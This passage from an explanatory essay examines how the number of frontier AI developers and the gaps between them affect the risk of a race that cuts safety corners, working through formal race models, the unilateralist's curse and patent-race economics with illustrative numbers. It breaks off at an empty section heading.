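# Few or many developers at the AI frontier: how their number and closeness change the risk of a race

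## What it means for the frontier to be concentrated or dispersed

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them. Many researchers worry that rivalry pushes these companies to train and release models before anyone knows how dangerous the models are, and some conclude that fewer companies, or one company well ahead of the rest, would be safer.

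Suppose a developer has just finished training a model and must decide whether to spend another two months testing it. If it is two years ahead of everyone else, waiting loses it two months of sales and leaves it twenty-two months ahead. If it is one of three developers with equally good models, it falls behind unless the other two also wait. If it is one of six, the other five would all have to wait. With six developers, there are also more places where something can go wrong, and an agreement to wait would need all six to sign. Moving from one developer far ahead to three level ones changes both the number of developers and the distance between them, while moving from three to six changes only the number. People who write about AI races often combine number and distance into a single scale from concentrated to dispersed.

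### Terms

A frontier developer is an organisation whose best AI model is at or near the highest capability reached so far. Because "near" is a matter of judgement and laws need a clear threshold, legislators use a proxy. *California SB 53* (2025, in the AGORA archive) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer can pass that threshold and still be a year behind the leader. To allow for this, the law requires a state department to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definition so that it fits developers who are actually at the frontier.

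The capability gap, or lead, is the distance between the leading developer and the next, measured in benchmark points or months of progress. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, used both units to measure how far other models trailed the best closed models, whose trained parameters their makers keep private. Months are more useful here because a developer can compare them directly with the length of a test. When the whole field speeds up, the same gap in points equals fewer months. Both units normally describe publicly available models, but companies have newer ones in house. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models rival firms whose internal capabilities become visible only after a lag, so two developers can look level when one is months ahead. Near-parity means that several frontier developers are within weeks or a few months of each other.

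Fragmentation is the division of frontier development among more developers, and consolidation is the reverse. The number of developers could go from three to six because each company splits in half, with the same chips and staff in total, or because three newcomers enter with their own. Findings about one case may not hold for the other. In the working paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, whereas in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each added developer has its own computing power.

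Safety effort is the time, computing power and staff that a developer puts into lowering the chance of harm instead of advancing capability. The two months of testing are an example. Hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe may occur, given that it has not yet occurred. The catastrophe Gan has in mind is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

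In a contest, developers compete for a prize, and one developer's better chance of winning lowers another's. Three evenly matched developers might each have a one-in-three chance of becoming the market leader. If one skips testing and raises its chance to 40%, the other two drop to 30% each. If all three skip it, they are back at one in three, with less testing done. This can be a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own, because a developer that resumed testing while the others hurried would fall behind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, the others match the cut to protect their position, and all of them end up in roughly the same order as before, having invested less in safety than they would have liked. Testing can be the equilibrium instead if the time saved by skipping it adds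 little to anyone's chance of winning, or if all the developers think an untested model might well ruin them too.

### Four things called concentration

The number of developers and the gap between them can vary separately, so two companies may be two years apart and six may be level. If one of six companies is two years ahead of the other five, the field may or may not count as concentrated, depending on whether the speaker means the number of developers or the gap between them.

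Concentration can also refer to who owns the computing power used for the largest training runs, the long computations that produce a model. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It describes OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, as almost entirely dependent on these large companies for access to computing power. Google differs because a laboratory inside a larger company presumably uses mostly its parent's chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Ownership and use differ enough that Epoch AI now tracks them separately, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the computing power that five of the top developers use, whoever owns it. Two developers that compete hard for customers may therefore rent from the same owner, which could in principle slow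 both down.

The frontier can also be concentrated or dispersed in where training physically happens. One company can spread its training runs over several countries, and several rivals can rent data center space in the same region. Location affects which government can send inspectors or cut the power, and how many buildings a thief has to get into. It has much less effect on whether a developer feels hurried.

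A policy can change one of these without changing the others. Merging the leading companies into a single project, as some propose, would reduce the number of developers to one, but the chips could stay with the same owners in the same buildings.

### Rivalry, the gap and the share of the danger

The number and closeness of developers could affect risk through five channels, not all of which push it in the same direction: rivalry for a prize, the size of the gap between developers, the share of the danger that each developer counts as its own, the number of separate chances for an accident or a reckless decision, and the difficulty of agreeing.

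Rivalry is the most familiar source of race risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assume that each team wants to finish first and will skimp on precautions if it has to. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, add that this can happen even when every team understands the danger, since each may still divert resources from safety to beat the others. The effect of adding rivals is less obvious. Each developer has more competitors to beat, which makes speed more attractive, but also a smaller chance of winning, which gives it less reason to take risks.

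The gap between developers works differently, because it determines how long the leader can spend on caution without losing its lead. A developer twenty-four months ahead can spend two months on testing and stay ahead, while a developer one month ahead can't. This is the argument for wanting a clear leader, but a leader with no close rival might see no reason to test. A developer far behind may stop trying to catch up, or it may decide that it can only catch up by cutting corners.

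Even without any prize, several developers would tend to go too fast, because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan calls the part that falls on others, which the developer therefore ignores, the hazard externality. Suppose that a catastrophe would destroy 300 billion dollars of value in the AI industry, divided equally among the developers, and that one developer's hurry raises the chance of it by one percentage point. The expected loss to the industry is 3 billion dollars. A sole developer bears all of that, one of three bears 1 billion and one of six bears half a billion, while the gain from arriving sooner goes to whoever hurried. A monopoly would remove the externality within the industry, but the sole developer would still ignore losses to everyone else, which make up most of the loss in a real catastrophe.

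### Separate chances of disaster

Each developer is also a separate chance for something to go wrong. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is then 5% with one developer, about 14% with three (1 − 0.95³) and about 26% with six (1 − 0.95⁶). This calculation doesn't include any effect of racing or of the gap between developers.

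The rise from 5% to 26% assumes that developers fail independently, which is probably false. Frontier developers build similar kinds of models, read the same research and hire each other's staff. If they all rely on a method with a hidden flaw, the flaw can turn up in every model at once. If the whole 5% came from a shared flaw, six developers would be no more likely to have a disaster than one. If three of the five percentage points came from a shared flaw and the rest from each developer's own mistakes, the total would be about 9% for three developers and 14% for six, compared with 26% for six independent developers. These numbers are made up to illustrate the effect of the assumption.

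A second assumption is that each developer's 5% stays the same as others join. If six developers divide the work that three used to do, each may create less danger than each of the three did. Gan considers both the case where the industry's total danger stays fixed as developers are added and the case where each developer adds its own.

Adding up each developer's own chance of an accident can also underestimate the total risk, because some dangers arise only when the work of different developers is combined. Critch and Krueger imagine one group running a powerful AI system that lacks a key ability, and a second group publishing an algorithm that supplies it. The system learns of the algorithm and becomes something that neither group intended to build or took steps to make safe.

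Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg make the argument about reckless decisions in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider a group whose members want only the common good, and in which any member can alone take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates the step's value with some random error and takes the step if the estimate is positive. When the true value is negative, the step still happens if just one member's estimate is too high by enough to make it positive. If each member has a chance p of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of n members does is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for accidents.

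If errors in estimating a step's value are normally distributed, and the true value is one standard deviation of those errors below zero, a single decision-maker wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does so is about 40% in a group of three, 50% in a group of four and 65% in a group of six, even if nobody is biased or selfish. The average estimate tends to be more accurate in a larger group, but the highest estimate tends to be further above the true value, and whether anyone goes ahead depends on the highest estimate. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of rabbits in Australia, which many people could have introduced. In 1859 one landowner did, thinking that a few could do little harm.

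Publishing a dangerous model's parameters is subject to the unilateralist's curse, because one release is enough and nobody can take it back. In principle, a developer can correct for the curse by asking what it would think if it knew it was the most optimistic of the group. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, the value of acting and the errors in estimating that value both have a standard deviation of one. Each decision-maker should then act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two of them, and above 1 when there are four. Competing developers have a commercial reason to lower their threshold instead.

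Bostrom and colleagues raise the best-known objection themselves. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who went ahead against the judgement of everyone around them, and a rule of deferring to the group might have stopped it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it. I don't think the second point is very reassuring about AI companies, which earn money by going ahead. A more serious difficulty is that developers may make the same errors. If all six are too optimistic in the same way, having only one of them would not have helped.

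### The difficulty of agreeing

A sole developer that wants to wait needs nobody's consent. Three developers have three pairwise relationships to manage, and six have fifteen. When a plan needs everyone, any one member can block it, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with a veto. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling, and it is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of refusing a pause, the pause fails 27% of the time with three developers and 47% of the time with six. A government can also impose a common rule, meaning a speed limit or safety requirement that binds every frontier developer at once, without getting them all to agree, but it has to find them all and check what they are doing.

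Closeness can make a pause easier to agree on, because developers who are level give up about the same amount by waiting and none has an obvious complaint about the terms. A developer with a lead, by contrast, may suspect that a pause is a way for the others to catch up. But closeness also makes cheating more rewarding, since a month of secret work is enough to take the lead.

The evidence comes from formal models, laboratory experiments, studies of other fields, measurements of the frontier, and the record of what developers and governments have done. The models' results depend on assumptions about the prize and the danger. Experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) use short, stylised races in which players risk only their own loss. Other fields differ from AI in the consequences of failure. There has been only one AI industry,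 so its record cannot be compared with that of one with fewer developers.

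## Models of the number of rivals and the gap between them

Armstrong and colleagues built the best-known formal model of an AI race. They circulated it in 2013 and published it in *AI & Society* in 2016, and several later models extend it. It is simple enough to solve by hand, so readers can see exactly where the number of teams and the gap between them enter the calculation.

### A race between n teams

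In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which represents its talent, money and other resources. This capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

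A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. If μ is 0.5, that point is enough for the weakest team to beat a fully cautious team of the highest capability. If μ is 5, capabilities differ by up to five points, so one point often doesn't change who wins.

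The teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know.

### Teams that know nothing about capability

If no team knows even its own capability, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this state of ignorance in 2013, when groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

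Let one team lower its safety by a small amount ε. Its score rises by ε. Whatever the best rival's score is, the chance that the team would have fallen short of it by less than ε is about ε/μ, so its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, which makes the gain esε/μ. The cost is that the team's AI is now more likely to fail in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases have probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

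s = μ/(en), or 1 if μ/(en) is above 1.

The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With μ = e = 1 it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

In this model, adding rivals reduces the downside of cutting corners but doesn't change the gain. A smaller chance of winning therefore makes a team more willing to take risks. A team with four equal rivals loses four times out of five, and when it loses, its own precautions make no difference.

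### Teams that know only their own capability

In the next case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. In equilibrium, a more capable team has a higher score, so a team with capability x wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable. The probability of this is (x/μ)^(n−1).

Lowering safety by ε lets the team overtake rivals slightly more capable than itself. Scores rise with capability at the rate 1 − s′(x), where s′(x) is the rate at which safety rises with capability, so the team can now beat rivals up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) above it. Its chance of winning goes up by that amount times (n − 1)x^(n−2)/μ^(n−1), and each unit of that chance is worth es(x). The cost is again ε times the chance of winning anyway, ε(x/μ)^(n−1). Setting gain equal to cost and cancelling leaves

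e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)).

A straight line s(x) = kx solves this if k = 1/K, where K = en − e + 1. A team's safety is therefore x/K, up to the maximum of 1, which it reaches when its capability is K. At e = 0.5, K is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five, so a team with capability below 3 takes fewer precautions with four rivals than with one.

The most capable team wins, and the highest of n capabilities averages nμ/(n + 1). If μ is below K, no team is completely safe, and the probability of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K). With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the probability is 56% for two teams and 72% for five.

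If μ is above K, a disaster can happen only if the winner's capability is below K, which means all n teams must be below K. The probability of that is (K/μ)^n. In that case, the winner's capability averages nK/(n + 1) and its safety averages n/(n + 1), so a disaster follows with probability 1/(n + 1). The overall probability of disaster is therefore (K/μ)^n/(n + 1). With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, it is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five, so in this case adding teams makes the race safer.

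The reversal happens because a field of five usually contains at least one strong team, which knows that it will probably win and takes care, even though each team is more reckless in a field of five than in a field of two. With two teams, each has a 30% chance of a capability below 1.5, and both fall below it 9% of the time. A third of those cases end in disaster. With five teams, each has a 60% chance of a capability below 3, but all five fall below it only 7.8% of the time, and a sixth of those cases end in disaster. I think this is a weak argument for more developers, because at e = 0.5 five teams become safer than two only when μ is above about 3.8, where the risk has already fallen to about 5% for both.

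### Teams that know everyone's capability

With public information, only the top two teams matter. Let Δ be the gap in capability between them. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, and if it does so it receives about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it receives (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which means if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

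s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is above 1.

This is the highest level of safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the second team could win by choosing a safety of 0.4. Winning would then be worth 0.4 to the second team and losing only 0.3, so it would choose to win. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, winning and losing are both worth 0.2 to the second team, and the leader stays ahead. The probability of disaster is then 60%.

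To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues integrate over the possible gaps. The chance that the gap between the best two of n teams is larger than Δ is (1 − Δ/μ)^n, and integrating that from 0 to μ gives an average gap of μ/(n + 1). If μ is no greater than e, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). With μ = e = 1, that is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. If μ is greater than e, some gaps are wide enough for complete safety, and the integral stops at e:

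probability of disaster = 1 − [μ/(e(n + 1))] × [1 − (1 − e/μ)^(n+1)].

The probabilities of disaster at e = 0.5 are as follows.

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on μ, which measures how much capability matters. When it matters a lot, knowing everyone's is worse, because the race is then dangerous whenever the top two teams happen to be close. If teams know only their own capability, the race is dangerous only when every team is weak, which is rare.

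### More teams at the same gap

With public information, the leader's safety is the gap divided by the enmity, Δ/e, so it doesn't depend directly on the number of teams. If the gap is 0.2 and the enmity is 1, the probability of disaster is 80% whether the leader has one rival or nine. Adding teams raises the average risk only because more teams in the same range of capability tend to be closer together. With μ = 1, the average gap between the top two teams is 0.33 when there are two teams, 0.25 for three, 0.17 for five and 0.09 for ten.

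A newcomer's effect on the risk therefore depends on its capability. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.6, the second team has 0.4, and the enmity is 1, so the risk is 80%. A third team at 0.3 leaves the risk unchanged. One at 0.55 cuts the gap between the top two teams to 0.05 and raises the risk to 95%. One at 0.9 becomes the new leader with a gap of 0.3, and the risk falls to 70%.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. With public information, a merger between the fourth and fifth teams would not change the risk unless it produced a contender for one of the top two places. Frontier AI is between the public and private cases, since developers can't test each other's unreleased models. To the extent that developers have to guess where their rivals stand, the number of rivals itself affects the risk. These results apply when newcomers bring their own capability,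 not when an existing team splits.

### What the leader gives up by being careful

A leader whose gap is at least e chooses complete safety. This result formalizes the claim that a lead allows caution, but it also assumes that the leader loses nothing by being slow as long as it still wins, and that it loses everything it was racing for if there is a disaster. A company that sells AI loses revenue every month it waits, and much of the damage from a disaster would fall on other people. Such a company might use only part of its lead for safety, even if the lead is large enough for complete safety.

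Safety also slows every team at a fixed rate, with each unit of safety lowering a team's score by one point. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep this assumption in their model but call it restrictive. They cite earlier work by Trager and others in which states choose more safety when the trade-off is more sharply curved.

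Buyers could further reduce the score a developer loses by being safe. A bank might pay more for a model that doesn't leak its customers' data, and the revenue would fund faster development. Suppose each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by k points instead of one. By the overtaking argument, the leader then chooses a safety of Δ/(ke). If k is 0.5, a gap of 0.2 with an enmity of 0.5 allows a safety of 0.8 instead of 0.4. If k is zero, even level rivals choose complete safety. Demand from buyers probably lowers k more for reliability and privacy, which they can check and benefit from, than for precautions against a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who aren't customers.

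In the model one team takes everything, but several AI companies can make money at once, and a company that expects to do well in second place has less to fear from losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a way to make losing less bad deliberately, in which firms pledge a share τ of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If a firm regards money going to those causes as a fraction d as bad as a disaster, the pledge multiplies the enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). With half the profits pledged and d = 0.4, an enmity of 0.8 falls to 0.5. A gap of 0.2 then allows a safety of 0.4 instead of 0.25.

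### When luck also decides the winner

If two teams are exactly level, reducing the enmity between them doesn't help unless it falls to zero. Their gap is zero, so Δ/e is zero, and even two companies that would barely mind losing to each other take no precautions. This odd result comes from the assumption that the higher score always wins, however small the difference.

Emery-Xu and colleagues replace that assumption in a race between two states. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 5, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50. As m goes to infinity, the leader's safety becomes Δ/e again.

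If one of two rivals who know they are level lowers its safety, s, by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, where m reflects how much an advantage in speed improves the odds. Winning is worth es more than losing, where e is enmity. But half the time the rival would have won anyway, so the cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss balance when s = 2/(me), up to the maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, level rivals choose complete safety if m is 2, a safety of 0.44 if m is 5 and 0.22 if m is 10. Near-parity is therefore much less dangerous when a small advantage in speed improves the odds only slightly.

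For the same reason, a lead reduces the risk less in this model than in that of Armstrong and colleagues. With an enmity of 1 and m = 5, two evenly matched rivals each choose a safety of 0.40, so the risk of disaster is 60%. If they are 0.4 apart instead, the leader raises its safety to 0.58 and the laggard lowers its own to 0.31. The overall risk falls only to 52%, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues the same change takes it from 100% to 60%. The fall is smaller here because the leader wins only 65% of the time, and the laggard, which wins the rest, has become less careful.

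Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that m is high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when nobody knows which approach will work. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast the remaining time fairly well and was spending heavily to finish sooner. Frontier AI has features of both cases, because developers can predict part of the gain from a larger training run, but any of them could find a new training method.

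Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. In a worked example with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because a weak competitor stops gambling when it learns that it is far behind, and this benefit outweighs the harm of close competitors learning that they are close.

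A competitor can also be wrong about the gap. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The United States hurried to catch up, and by 1961, when it learned its mistake, it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a risky race that better information might have prevented. The case is good evidence that a believed gap affects behaviour, but missile counts measure speed and spending and don't show how many precautions anyone skipped.

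### When losing teams can also cause a disaster

In the original model, adding a tenth team at a fixed gap is harmless partly because only the winner's AI ever runs. In reality, losing developers also train and deploy models. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average, with weight γ on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's.

When neither side knows its capability, this multiplies the equilibrium safety level by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), provided the level was already below its maximum. With equal weights and an enmity of 0.9, safety falls by 45%. Each side now bears the full loss of speed from its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so it leaves more of the precautions to the other.

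With public information, the laggard is also less careful than the leader. In the limit of a fully decisive race, the laggard's safety is 1 − e times the leader's, where e is enmity, so it takes half the leader's precautions at an enmity of 0.5 and none at an enmity of 1. This doesn't affect the risk in the original model, because the laggard never wins. But if a laggard's system can cause a disaster without winning, each additional laggard adds danger even when it is far behind. The claim that only the gap matters therefore depends heavily on the assumption that losers do no damage.

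### Rivals who can wait

A single choice of safety level also leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is better understood. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states with no fixed number of periods. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level in each period. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, at level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 the technology is safe. A state gets 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster.

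If two states are level at knowledge level 2 and both wait for safety, each has an even chance of losing the race, which gives it an expected loss of e/2, where e is the enmity between them. A cautious attempt with the weaker version would end the race with probability p, through either a victory or a disaster, and cause a disaster with probability d. The attempt removes pe/2 of the expected loss from waiting but adds an expected loss of d, so it is worth making if pe is greater than 2d. When d is 1%, as in one of the paper's worked examples, and p is 13%, an enmity of about 0.15 is enough to stop both states from waiting.

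A lagging state's choice depends on how much it minds losing (its enmity). At level 1, it barely understands the only version it can use. If its enmity is moderate, or that version has little chance of winning, the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous when it catches up. If its enmity is high and the version works fairly well, the laggard gambles on it at once. Catching up would then make the race safer, because the state could get the same performance from a version it understood better. The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes such a laggard as "willing to cut corners to gamble for advantage".

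A lead can also fail to make the leader careful. If the leader expects the laggard to gamble, it has a reason to deploy early and end the race before the laggard causes a disaster that would harm both. This cannot happen in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, because the leader picks a safety level at which the second team gives up.

Whether states deploy their most powerful version also depends on how dangerous it is. In a numerical example with an enmity of 0.3, Stafford and colleagues find that both states always deploy it if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard holds back, and above 20% there is one in which the leader also holds back until the laggard catches up. Making the powerful version somewhat safer can therefore raise the total risk, because states may then deploy it when they would otherwise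 have held back.

These results are for the safest equilibrium in each case, so real rivals could do worse. The gap is a whole level of knowledge, which is hard to translate into months. Numerical examples with three states give a similar pattern. One leader and two laggards is the safest arrangement when enmity is low or the less advanced technology works badly, and a three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and that technology works well. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest.

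Stafford and colleagues conjecture that adding competitors would raise the risk, because a state that is level with one rival can hope to win by waiting, and that hope shrinks as the number of rivals grows. In their model, more competitors could also raise the risk for a simpler reason, which is that six states are more likely than two to include one at the distance where gambling looks attractive.

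### Patent races

Long before anyone modelled AI races, economists studied the effect of being ahead or behind in patent races, where firms spend money on research and the first to make a discovery takes the reward. These models don't include the possibility of a disaster, so they cover how hard firms compete but not what they do about safety.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) first models two firms whose chance of a discovery grows with their experience. The research would be profitable for one firm but not for both. If one starts slightly earlier, the other drops out immediately, even though its chance of winning would have been almost as good. Both firms can foresee that, if they both stayed in, the leader would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever its rival does. From then on the follower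 would expect to lose money and would have to leave, so it leaves at the start.

The argument fails if the follower can leapfrog the leader. This can happen when the research has stages, because a firm with less experience may still finish the first stage sooner. It can also happen when firms see each other's progress only after a delay, so that a follower can catch up before the leader responds. In these races, firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and once one is far enough ahead, the others drop out. As the delay shrinks to zero, even the smallest lead is again enough to end the competition.

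*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) finds that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts increase as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage race, where both firms speed up if the follower draws level. Laboratory support is mixed. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), average effort was highest among tied players. But in an earlier test of the Harris and Vickers model, also called *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind.

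If effort comes at the expense of safety, these models agree with Armstrong and colleagues that developers take less care when the race is close. They also suggest that a small lead in AI won't discourage followers. AI developers build successive generations of models and keep the newest in house for a while, which gives a follower the stages and the delay it needs to leapfrog the leader. A follower can also earn money from a second-best model, whereas a firm that comes second in a patent race usually can't profit from its invention. A developer a few months behind therefore has good reasons to stay in the race, and the leader has to plan for being overtaken.

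## Models of splitting the industry among more developers

Two economic models from 2026 cover the two ways the number of AI developers can rise. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms. In Gan's model, a newcomer brings its own computing power without reducing anyone else's.

### Dividing a fixed pool

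Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety delays AGI but lowers the probability of "doom", a catastrophe that hits every firm, whichever one causes it. Dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts some of them from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

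A much simpler race with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Let n firms share 1 unit of money equally. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of all the money spent on speed. If the firms together spend S on safety, the winner's AI is safe with probability 0.8S. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, and every firm loses 1 in a disaster.

If each firm spends x on speed, a firm that moves a small amount ε from safety to speed raises its chance of winning by ε(n − 1)/(n²x). Winning beats losing only if the AI is safe, so the gain is that amount times 0.8S. The cost is that a safe outcome becomes less likely by 0.8ε. A safe outcome is worth 1/n to the firm on average and a disaster costs it 1, which makes the cost 0.8ε(1 + 1/n). In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, and the firms together spend

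(n − 1)/(2n)

of the pool on speed. That is a quarter for two firms, a third for three and five-twelfths for six. The probability of disaster is 40% with two firms, 47% with three and 53% with six. A sole firm wins whatever it does, so it can spend almost everything on safety, and its risk is 20%.

Splitting the industry among more developers makes speed more attractive to each firm for two reasons. The firm's rivals together have a larger chance of winning, so it has more to gain by taking some of that chance from them. The firm is also less likely to be the one that profits from a safe AI, so it loses less by making safety less likely.

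In this simple race, any firm's safety work protects everyone, and risk increases only because of the shift toward speed. If safety work protected only the firm that paid for it, splitting the pool among six firms would increase risk further, because each would have to pay for the same precautions with a sixth of the money.

### Racing when winning has negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* identifies a critical market size, a number of firms below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. When there are more firms than this, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

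The critical size in the simple race is four firms. The probability of disaster is then 50%, so the winner is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1. With six firms, winning is worth −0.07 on average, and all six would do better if nobody built AGI. But a firm that can't stop the others would still rather win, because losing is worth −0.53: the loser faces the same disaster with no chance of the prize.

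Dziuda says a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they were in the market, so they may as well take part and hope to win. Her explanation appears in an account of the research published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. According to the account, this may be why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want regulation that binds everyone. This behaviour fits the model, but executives might also behave this way if they privately thought the danger was small, or expected regulation to hurt smaller competitors more.

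In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026; first version December 2025) reaches a similar result for two players who choose when to deploy AGI. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which both players rush to deploy even though deployment has negative expected value. Tan assumes that the second player to deploy gets roughly nothing.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of catastrophe, a prize of 100, and a loss of 1,000 for each player if the catastrophe happens. Deploying first is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −230, and letting the rival deploy is worth −0.3 × 1,000 = −300. If the loss is 2,000 instead, the two figures are −530 and −600. Deploying is better by 70 in both cases because the player faces the same expected loss whoever deploys, so the loss cancels out of the comparison. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

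A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't discourage the players, but it makes deployment less worthwhile. In the example, the prize has to exceed 429 for deployment to be worthwhile when a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, and 857 when the loss is 2,000, so the suicide region widens as the loss grows. Tan also expects that smaller disasters along the way would not stop the race, since the winner would still take everything.

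The cancellation holds only if the rival deploys when the player waits. If waiting led the rival to wait too, the player would be choosing between −230 and 0. Tan defends the assumption by starting the analysis when the race is already under way, and contrasts this with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two players decide beforehand whether to cooperate. In that work, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI would exceed the gain from moving first.

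The danger must also be the same whoever deploys. If the player's own system had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's had 30%, the size of the catastrophe would matter again and would favour the safer system. If both players would eventually deploy, and each deployment carried its own risk, holding back would remove some of the danger. The suicide region therefore describes two similar developers racing to take one decisive step better than it describes several companies releasing a series of models.

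Tan proposes two separate remedies, holding developers liable for catastrophes and making the winner share enough of the prize, as in the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues modelled. In a two-player game, Tan finds that liability eliminates the suicide region if it equals the combined harm to both players, which is twice the harm to either one. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but Tan argues that liability would still deter developers because they can't know whether a failure of their system would be survivable. This argument assumes that developers expect to be able to pay for survivable disasters, but a company facing damages far above its value has little more to lose.

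### When more resources make firms safer

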